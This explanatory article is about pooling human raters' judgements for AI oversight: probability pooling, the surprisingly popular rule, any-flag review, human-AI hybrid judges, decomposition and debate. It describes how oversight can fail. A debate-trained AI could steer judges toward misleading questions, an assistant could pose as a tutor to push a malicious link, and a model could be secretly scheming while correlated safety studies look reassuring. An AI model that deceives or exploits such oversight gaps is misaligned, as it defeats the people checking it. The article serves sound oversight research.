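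Items with known answers would reveal the raters' real accuracies, but a rule that treats the raters as independent could still go wrong. If A were right 80% of the time, A's verdict would carry odds of 4 to 1. Two copies of the chatbot's answer would carry odds of (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, and would outweigh A's verdict despite being less reliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which assuming independence produces a nearly certain but wrong verdict, even though the method uses the correct accuracy for each judge. The paper also proves that in some cases such a rule keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges are added, even though every judge is better than chance.

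Their alternative also estimates which judges tend to agree with each other, and it did better than the older methods on three real datasets rated by AI judges. It would be harder to use with people, because two raters from a large online pool may have rated few or none of the same items.

The method also requires the average rater to do better than a coin flip. Gao and Zhou explain that the votes alone fit two opposite sets of answers equally well, one in which the raters are mostly right and one in which they are mostly wrong. Single raters were right 45.8% of the time on Liar's Bench, the deception task, so the method could give the most weight there to the people who were wrong most often.

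The method can also fail when raters specialise. In an example Gao and Zhou analyse, half of the raters are 80% accurate on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, and the other half do the reverse. The method gives more weight to the first half, so it gets too many rare items wrong. With enough raters, a simple majority vote handles both types, because the guesses cancel out. A developer who uses the method with raters who mostly check arithmetic could give too little weight to the few who understand the cracked beam.

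### Asking for probabilities

Raters can say how likely a claim is to be true instead of choosing yes or no. One way to combine these probabilities is to convert each one, *r*, to log odds, ln[*r* / (1 − *r*)], then average the log odds and convert the average back to a probability. Log odds are 0 at 50% and move away from 0 quickly near 0% or 100%, so confident raters have more influence.

Suppose three raters put the chance that a claim is true at 90%, 40% and 40%. A majority vote rejects the claim by two to one. Averaging the raters' log odds (2.20, −0.41 and −0.41) gives 0.46, or a 61% chance that the claim is true. But if past items show that the first rater is right only 60% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, the developer should replace 90% with 60%, a correction called calibration. The combined estimate then falls to 47%, and the panel rejects the claim.

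*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) tested these rules on ratings from 376 people. Each person rated all 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, with 20 seconds for each. The researchers calibrated each person's ratings using their record on 600 claims, then tested the calibrated ratings on the other 600.

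| Rule | Accuracy | Ratings per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person | about 62% | 1 |
| Majority vote | about 70% | 10 or more |
| Average of the probabilities | about 73% | 10 |
| Average of the log odds | about 77% | 50 or more |
| Average after calibrating each person | about 82% | 50 or more |
| Model of each person's habits, with no answer key | about 83% | 50 or more |

Calibrating each person separately helped, but applying one correction to everybody made no difference, probably because some people are overconfident and others are not. The method in the last row extends Dawid and Skene's idea from yes-or-no verdicts to probabilities. It did as well as calibration without using any known answers, though it had a great deal of data on each person.

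Few developers will collect 50 ratings for one chatbot answer. Individual calibration gave a statistically significant improvement with as few as three ratings per claim, but the 82% is a poor estimate of what a panel of three would achieve.

The panel's combined probability may also be wrong even if its yes-or-no answer is right. Adding the log odds treats every rating as separate evidence, which made the panel overconfident in this experiment. Averaging them treats all the ratings as the same evidence, and it made the panel underconfident. One compromise is to multiply the average log odds by the effective number of raters. In the uncorrected example above, adding gives 80% and averaging gives 61%. If the three raters count as 1.9 independent ones, the compromise gives about 71%. Stinson and colleagues found that 100 or fewer claims with known answers were enough to correct the combined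 probabilities. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) proves that vote shares are reliable as probabilities only if the crowd is very accurate, so a four-to-one vote doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right.

Probabilities are least useful on misleading items, where Koriat found that people who share the popular mistake tend to be the more confident ones.

### The surprisingly popular answer

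Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people say it is Philadelphia. When Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked about this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, people who were right and people who were wrong were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence didn't help. The researchers also asked people to predict how others would vote. Their rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

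In their hypothetical example, 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were not, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which case is real. To complete the example, suppose people think both cases are equally likely before they consider what they personally remember.

- Someone who votes yes now thinks the chance that Philadelphia is the capital is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will vote yes.
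- Someone who votes no thinks the chance is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and so predicts that 66% will vote yes.

Out of 100 people, 60 vote yes and 40 vote no, so the average prediction is 73% for yes and 27% for no. The rule correctly chooses "no" because its 40% share of the votes is well above the predicted 27%.

This rule works only if some raters have evidence for the right answer and expect others to lack it, while the rest expect more agreement than they get. If raters can't predict the vote and enter 50%, the average prediction moves towards 50%. In this example, the rule picks the wrong answer again if more than about 57% of raters do that.

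The rule also loses some accuracy on ordinary questions, especially in small panels. With five ideal raters, it gives yes as the answer only if at least four of them answer yes. It is then right 92% of the time when the true answer is yes, compared with 99% for a majority vote, but 66% of the time when the true answer is no, compared with 32% for a majority vote.

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that the improvement was not statistically significant for the dermatologists judging skin lesions, most likely because they were all experts and their knowledge varied less.

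The art results may be the most relevant to AI oversight. Professionals knew that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitated to price any work that high. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Raters who know that nearly all transcripts are harmless may hesitate in the same way, and a majority vote would count that shared assumption once for every rater.

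This rule might also work for the cracked beam, because anyone who knows why 90% is wrong probably also knows that it is a common mistake. But if training has produced a new kind of misleading answer, the few raters who notice the flaw may not know how many others will miss it. Predictions also can't help if nobody notices the flaw.

### Acting on a single flag

Requiring raters to agree may be the wrong rule when they are searching for flaws. Under an any-flag rule, the developer rejects or rechecks an output if any rater reports a problem. One success is enough, as in Lorge and Solomon's first formula for groups, so five raters who each independently notice a flaw 30% of the time catch it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The same formula applies to false alarms, so if each rater wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, the panel wrongly flags 23% of them.

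The table compares this with stricter rules for the same five raters. Its last two columns are for a hypothetical 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are flawed.

| Rule | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged | Flaws caught per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater only | 30% | 5% | 3 | 50 |
| Any flag | 83% | 23% | 8 | 224 |
| At least two flags | 47% | 2.3% | 5 | 22 |
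| Majority (at least three flags) | 16% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 |

The majority vote misses most flaws, as one would expect when a typical rater misses them too. Compared with a single rater, the any-flag rule produces about 33 extra false alarms for each extra flaw it catches. That may be acceptable if the flaw is sabotage and a specialist can dismiss a false alarm in a minute. Requiring two flags catches more flaws than a single rater and produces fewer false alarms, but it takes five times as many ratings.

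A single flag is fairly weak evidence when the other four raters saw no flaw. With these figures, it multiplies the odds that the output is flawed by only 1.8, while two flags multiply them by 14. A developer with limited time to recheck outputs should start with those that have two flags.

The 83% also depends on every flaw being equally easy to notice. If raters notice half of the flaws 60% of the time and never notice the other half, each rater still catches 30% overall. Five of them catch only 49% with the any-flag rule, and adding similar raters cannot raise this above 50%.

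### Panels that review code

Code review is a good source of evidence because developers can often test whether a flaw a reviewer reports is real. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to manually check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate. This supports using several reviewers rather than relying on one experienced person.

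In the same experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which supports the warning about false alarms. Some may have found more only because they were more willing to report anything suspicious. Telling one reviewer to report every doubt could therefore provide part of the any-flag rule's benefit, along with some of its false alarms.

Newer studies of AI-written code offer less evidence on how many people should review it. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have found more problems, or the code may have been harder to understand. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how 32 engineers read code labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled, so it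 addresses how individuals review code, not how to combine their judgments.

There is better evidence on combining AI reviewers. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI agents 265 real code changes from software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all the changes had introduced a vulnerability. The best agent found and correctly explained 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. At least one of the eight did so for 91.3%, and all eight missed the remaining 23. If their misses were independent, we would expect fewer than one vulnerability to be missed by all eight. The other four agents found only one vulnerability that the top four had missed.

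In 68% of the misses, the agent had flagged a file that contained the vulnerability but described a different problem. A developer who followed such a report might fix the wrong thing. The researchers also didn't count how many reports were false alarms, so the 91.3% measures only what an any-flag rule could catch.

Adding reviewers may not be the cheapest way to improve error detection. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 tasks based on bugs that people had found in open-source software. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Prompting an agent to explore the code more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost. Human reviewers might also benefit more from better instructions than from another colleague, though people and AI agents may respond differently.

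### Discussion after separate judgements

An any-flag rule produces a list of suspected flaws, and somebody then has to decide which are real. If raters can demonstrate the flaws they find, the panel can make that decision itself. Each rater first records a verdict and the exact location of any problem, without seeing the others' work. The panel then discusses only the flagged outputs, and each member votes again.

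When the five raters above read separately, they flag 83% of the flawed outputs and 23% of the sound ones for discussion. If the flaws are arithmetic errors, and the group confirms 90% of the real ones and dismisses 80% of the false alarms, it catches 75% of all flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 4.5% of sound ones. Both figures are better than a single rater's. But if the raters are judging whether an agent meant to deceive its user, and the group does no better than a coin toss on each flag, it catches 42% and wrongly rejects 11%.

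Pointing to a flaw doesn't always convince people. In an online experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, a significant number of those who had missed a vulnerability found it after the researchers warned them it was there, but many others still could not. Raters should therefore back up a warning with a demonstration, such as an input that makes the program fail.

The order matters because a rater who has already heard that an output looks fine may stop searching. Yang, He and colleagues report a similar effect in a controlled study where expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected their attention, and the developers found a larger number of minor issues but no additional serious ones.

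Discussion is also more useful when raters have seen different evidence. In *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020), participants judged whether a coin was fair or biased from a rapid series of red and blue discs. Each person saw a different series and gave a separate verdict before joining the group, so everyone had new evidence to bring. Raters who have read the same short answer have less to tell each other, unless one of them noticed something the others missed.

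### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on the judgement and on what the developer knows about the raters.

| Kind of judgement | Suitable rule | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items, with a changing pool of raters | Majority or plurality vote | Separate verdicts | Most raters are wrong |
| Many similar items, with the same raters throughout | Weighting by estimated skill | Many ratings per person, preferably some known answers | Raters copy each other or share mistakes |
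| Factual claims about which raters are unsure | Calibrated probabilities | A record of each rater's past probabilities | Confident raters share a misconception |
| Common misconceptions that a minority can recognise | Surprisingly popular answer | Raters who can predict how others will vote | Predictions are guesses, or the panel is small |
| Serious flaws that a rater can demonstrate | Any flag, followed by discussion | Time to examine false alarms | Everyone misses the same flaws |
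| Serious flaws that are hard to prove | At least two flags, followed by a specialist's check | Several raters and a reliable specialist | Only one rater notices the flaw |
| Matters of taste or public values | Report the percentage on each side | A representative group | One answer hides a real division |

Different rules can suit different parts of one AI output. In the reply about the steel bridge, raters could each write down the year the bridge opened, and the developer could take the most common answer. For the thirty-year repair estimate, one rater who spots the double-counted fee should be enough to start a discussion. To judge the claim about the cracked beam, the developer needs either the surprisingly popular rule or, more simply, someone who knows statistics.

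## What panels add to AI judges, task decomposition and debate

An AI judge is often more accurate at checking answers than a panel of five people. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built judged 87.7% of the Gemini sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for their panels. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of items and panels on 49.9%. So even a panel that beats a single rater may be a waste of money unless it catches mistakes that the AI judge makes.

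### Sending doubtful items to people

A developer can let the AI judge decide most items and ask people only about those on which its confidence is low. This produces hybrid judgements, in which a fixed rule determines whether a person or the AI judge gives the verdict.

Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split each sentence into claims, search the web and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If the share was 62% or less, they used the human panel's verdict instead.

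This rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to panels. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly and the panels 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The panels needed about 1,540 ratings, or 5.5 per sentence, which is fewer than the 1,918 needed to rate every sentence once. When raters could see the evidence the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

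Xu and colleagues gained much less from the same approach. Their best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four items out of 952. Panels were right on about 85 items that GPT-5-mini got wrong, but the model's confidence didn't show which ones. On the three deception datasets, it was about as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones, so no confidence cut-off could have separated them.

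### The most a hybrid could gain

Shi and colleagues calculated the gain from a perfect rule for choosing between people and an AI judge. Per 1,000 items, the verdicts of unassisted panels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 split as follows.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 498 | 127 |
| Panel wrong | 155 | 220 |

They call the 127 items the opportunity, because using the panel's verdict there would correct Sonnet. The 155 items are the risk, because using the panel's verdict there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. An imaginary "oracle" that always picks the right verdict when either side has it would be right on 780 items. That is 127 more than Sonnet alone and 155 more than the panels alone. The gain over whichever source is better is therefore the smaller number:

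oracle gain = min(opportunity, risk)

Real rules have to guess. A rule improves on Sonnet only if it sends people more of the 127 items than of the 155.

The oracle gain depends on the two sources' accuracy and on how much their errors overlap. If two judges are wrong on exactly the same items, the gain is zero. On the study's test items, people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with those of either AI model, while Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. An oracle choosing between people and Sonnet would reach 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between the two models. On seven of the eight datasets, panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate than the panels overall.

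AI models probably share more errors with each other because they learn from similar text in similar ways. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as a reason to expect correlated mistakes in AI research. People and models also differ in how cautious they are. Among household robot tasks with explicit instructions, Shi and colleagues found 48 unsafe tasks that people rightly refused and Sonnet accepted, and two that Sonnet refused and people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people accepted.

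A large oracle gain doesn't prove that people know something useful. On the deception task, Liar's Bench, Sonnet was right 46.6% of the time, and an oracle choosing between Sonnet's answers and the panels' would be right 61.5% of the time. Replacing the panels with a coin flip would raise the oracle's accuracy to 73.3%, because the coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. The coin's errors would also be uncorrelated with Sonnet's. Different mistakes help only if the developer can tell which answer is right.

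### Why real rules fell short

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. This comparison is demanding because the better source was sometimes the people and sometimes the model. Compared with Sonnet alone, following whichever side was more confident raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9% across the whole test set, a small part of the 12 points available.

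The missed corrections were mostly on safety tasks. On unsafe robot plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that the panels got right. Three raters who all agree can only tie with that level of confidence, and the rule settled ties in the AI's favour. A developer worried about unsafe actions could settle ties in the panel's favour instead, but this would cause more unnecessary refusals.

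Rules based on an item's subject did no better. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people tended to catch an assistant manipulating its user, while GPT-5-mini was better at catching suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for an AI model that chose who should answer each item. With this method, accuracy averaged about one point lower than with the AI judge alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

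Human raters did look useful when Sonnet marked several answers to the same CulturalBench question as true. In those cases, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. Using the human answers on those questions would have gained about six points. But 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer, so telling Sonnet this might have worked as well without raters.

### What pooling adds inside a hybrid

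Asking several people instead of one helps less once an AI judge handles most of the work. In the following table, the hybrids in the top three rows use the best rule the researchers found. In the bottom row, the results for people judging alone cover only the 280 doubtful sentences, and the 89.9% is an estimate from the published accuracies.

| Items and AI judge | People alone: one rater → panel | Hybrid: one rater → panel |
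|---|---|---|
| Eight mixed datasets, GPT-5-mini | 43.5% → 49.9% | 69.2% → 69.3% |
| CulturalBench, Sonnet | 60.2% → 71.0% | 73.5% → 74.3% |
| FACTS, Sonnet | 71.2% → 80.4% | 85.8% → 86.2% |
| Gemini sentences with evidence, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1% → 84.5% | 89.9% → 91.3% |

A panel can't improve a verdict that the developer takes from the AI, and people decided at most 7% of the items in the top row. Pooling ratings still looks worthwhile on the Gemini sentences, where the rule assigned people items on which they were clearly better than the AI. If these panels also had about 5.5 ratings per sentence, each additional correct verdict required about 48 extra ratings, compared with 82 when panels judged every sentence without help.

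All of these AI judges are weaker than the leading models of December 2026, so the potential gain in accuracy from adding people may now be smaller. Panels were right on about 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. If they corrected the same share of errors by a judge that was right 95% of the time, the potential gain would be under two percentage points. Shi and colleagues also left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, which tends to make the potential gain larger.

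But nobody knows whether the share would stay the same. A stronger judge's remaining mistakes might be even harder for people to catch, or they might be odd errors that people notice at once. A developer can find out only by repeating the comparison with the current judge.

### A second person only when needed

The arrangement that Berger and colleagues tested doesn't need confidence scores, because a second person votes only when the first person and the AI disagree. It gives the same answers as a majority vote of two people and one AI, but the developer doesn't pay for the last vote when it can't change the result. In the 10 datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed on 22% to 49% of items, so each verdict took 1.2 to 1.5 people on average.

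If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all errors are independent:

accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the people are right, and where the second person sides with a correct AI against the first. Comparing this with *a* shows that the arrangement beats the AI alone only if:

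*a* / (1 − *a*) < [*h* / (1 − *h*)]²

Two people who are each right 70% of the time improve on an AI judge only if it is less than 84.5% accurate. If they are each right 80% of the time, the limit rises to 94.1%. Above these limits, the AI is more likely to be right than two people who both disagree with it.

The hotel review dataset, where the task was to spot fake reviews, is well beyond the limit. The AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and for these accuracies the formula predicts about 70%. Berger and colleagues reported an average gain over people with AI advice, not over the AI alone. Where advised people did worse than the AI, separate judgements narrowed the gap.

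Breast cancer screening provides evidence from expert raters on a much larger scale. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, forming a panel of two. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each examination for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see the AI's assessment.

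In one trial, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI support had reduced reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but this difference could be due to chance. Counting those cancers lets researchers check the radiologists' accuracy independently, because it can reveal tumours that both of them missed.

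The trial supports using an AI system to decide where a second expert opinion is worth having. We can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from those decisions and how much from the AI's help with reading the images, because the AI did both for women in the AI group. The trial also didn't test lay raters, or images that someone has optimised to look healthy.

### Splitting a judgement into smaller questions

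An AI judge can also make the question easier for people. In task decomposition, an AI system splits a difficult judgement into smaller questions, people or AI systems answer them, and a final step combines the answers. The natural use of a panel is to answer the smaller questions.

In the steel bridge example, the estimate of repair costs has a dozen steps. Suppose a rater judges each step correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent. One rater judges all twelve correctly 54% of the time. If three raters each check the whole estimate and vote on the result, that rises only to 56%. If they vote on every step, they get all twelve right 92% of the time. Decomposition makes voting more effective because it produces easy questions, on which voting removes a larger share of errors.

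The developer can get the same result with about 25 judgements instead of 36 if two raters check each step and a third decides only when the first two disagree.

But one misleading step can erase almost all of the panel's advantage. If raters are right only 30% of the time on one of the twelve steps, a single rater gets all twelve right 17% of the time, and a panel voting on every step does so 20% of the time.

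Xu and colleagues tested a version of decomposition with 59 people. GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine subtasks on average and answered them. People had to answer only the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, and GPT-5-mini then combined the answers. The table compares the resulting panel verdicts with those of unassisted panels on the items where the AI had been least confident.

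| Dataset | Items | Unassisted panel | Panel with subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 52.9% | 0.0% | 82.4% |

The factual questions in FACTS Search suit this method because each can be split into a chain of separate searches. People answered nearly half of the subtasks on that dataset, and the panels beat both unassisted people and the AI. On QuALITY, which asks about long stories, GPT-5-mini left only 0.5% of the subtasks to people. The improvement there is therefore weak evidence about human judgement, and the panels only matched the AI. The datasets have so few items that the gains on FACTS Search and Humanity's Last Exam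 each amount to two questions.

On the deception datasets, all 17 verdicts were wrong. That is far worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the fault probably lies in how GPT-5-mini divided the task. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A larger panel would have made the answers about gardening more reliable, but it still would not have been asked about the suspicious behavior.

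Shi and colleagues later had the model explain how each subtask related to the original question. On their SHADE-Arena transcripts, panels with subtasks were right 71.7% of the time, versus 61.0% for unassisted panels. This suggests the earlier failure was avoidable. However, Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, and its answers may have influenced the people who used its subtasks.

In both experiments, the researchers pooled people's final answers. They didn't have several people answer each subtask and combine those answers before moving on, so neither experiment tested the large gain in the bridge calculation. A good experiment would compare the accuracy of panels judging whole items with that of panels judging subtasks, using the same number of human judgements for each.

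### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to reduce the number of small questions a person has to answer. One AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. The attacker picks a step that it says is wrong, the defender breaks that step into smaller claims, and the attacker picks one of those. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can check, and that person's verdict decides the debate.

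For the bridge estimate, the attacker might point to the seventh step and say that the inspection fee appears twice. The defender would have to show where each amount comes from, and the judge would only need to check whether the third and seventh steps include the same fee. If people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, a panel of three raises this to 99.3% with two extra judgements. Having the panel vote on all twelve steps would have taken 24.

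This saving depends on the attacker finding the flaw and on the dispute ending at a question that people can answer. Training a system to win debates rewards it for steering them towards questions that mislead people. If it can move the argument to the cracked beam, where only 30% of raters see the mistake, a majority of three will be right only 22% of the time, so adding judges would help the dishonest side.

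Theory has dealt with judges' random errors more fully than with their shared ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows human judgement to be random, so the same question can receive different answers. Asking it repeatedly then gives an estimate of how likely each answer is, much as a panel does. But the theory treats those probabilities as the standard to aim for. If 70% of people would give the wrong answer about the beam, asking more of them would measure that percentage more precisely without correcting the error.

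There is little evidence that debate helps ordinary raters. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues showed people two write-ups by the AI fact-checker, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw only search results and selected evidence were right 73.3% of the time.

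However, this was a weak version of debate. It had one round, neither side replied to the other, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both answers. Raters also had twice as much to read as with any other kind of help. The researchers had too few ratings per sentence to test whether a panel would have judged the debates better. They note that earlier experiments found that debate helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, such as the text of a story, but helped little otherwise.

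### Combining the answers into one verdict

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a problem that remains even if panels answer most small questions well. Debate and similar methods usually assume that the answers fit together like steps in a proof. But when a developer assesses whether a new AI system is safe, the answers are probabilities, and they may all be wrong for the same reason.

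The paper gives the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. All ten rely on the same theory of how such models work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each paper would reach a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model were safe and 30% of the time if it were scheming. Each reassuring result then favours safety by 3 to 1. If the ten results were independent, together they would favour safety by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

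Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would be just as reassuring if the model were scheming. The ten results then favour safety by only about 20 to 1. If scheming and safety seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of scheming is now about 1 in 21 instead of 1 in 59,000. Another ten papers based on the same theory would barely change that chance.

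A panel can check that each paper describes its experiment correctly, but this does nothing about the 5%. The raters may add to the problem, because the paper lists shared human biases, similarities between AI researchers and shared research methods as sources of correlated errors. Some of these links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may be unknown.

Raters would be more useful here if the developer asked them about the shared theory directly. Suppose some experts think there is a 1% chance that the theory is wrong and others think 20%. The same ten papers then favour safety by about 100 to 1 or by 5 to 1, depending on whom the developer believes. A majority verdict that the theory is "probably right" would hide this disagreement, which matters more than any single paper.

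According to the paper, decomposition can still help if each small question is easier to judge than the original one, though whether this holds for safety research is an open question. Choosing and training judges more carefully and using structured discussion are, in the paper's view, unlikely to be enough by themselves. The paper suggests testing oversight methods on tasks that specialists can judge and other people can't, with the specialists supplying the reference answers.

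### More lay raters or one expert

Lay panels also have limits on such tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Xu and colleagues found that pooling raised accuracy from 38.3% to 44.3%. Both scores may be too high because the correct answer was always the first option.

When Rein and colleagues introduced the larger GPQA collection in 2023, they reported that people with or studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and had full web access. The Diamond questions are a selected subset, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but this 31-point gap is much larger than the six points gained by pooling.

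A lay panel could still be cheaper per correct answer than an expert. At the average cost in Xu and colleagues' study, two extra raters cost about £25 for each additional correct answer on GPQA. An expert who was right 65% of the time would have to charge no more than about £7 per question to match that cost. But a developer who needs 65% accuracy can't get it from three lay raters. GPT-5-mini scored 68.2% on the same questions, so neither kind of rater would be the obvious choice if the aim were only to answer them.

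Lay people can improve at tasks that depend more on care and practice than on specialist knowledge, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did. Those fact-checkers also slowed from about 25 sentences an hour to about 13, although the later figure includes people who also had AI assistance to read. Extra time alone improves accuracy less reliably. Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time didn't consistently make people more accurate.

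A developer with a limited budget for experts can use them as tie-breakers. Berger and colleagues grouped people by how well they did without AI. When the first person was a low performer, adding a high performer as tie-breaker was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice. Adding another low performer was about one point less accurate than giving advice.

Suppose a lay rater is right 75% of the time, an AI judge 88% and an expert 95%. If their errors are independent, the lay rater and the AI disagree on 31% of items. Sending only those items to the expert gives about 95% overall accuracy, the same as sending the expert every item.

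Shared errors make this less attractive, because the expert never sees an item on which the lay rater and the AI are both wrong. Both are wrong on 30 items out of 1,000 if their errors are independent, and on about 88 if their errors have the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured. With that correlation, overall accuracy falls to about 90% even if the expert does equally well on the remaining disagreements. The developer can check for shared errors by also sending the expert a random sample of items on which the other two agreed. In a sample of 100, the expert should find about four errors if the mistakes are independent, and about ten if their correlation is 0.41.
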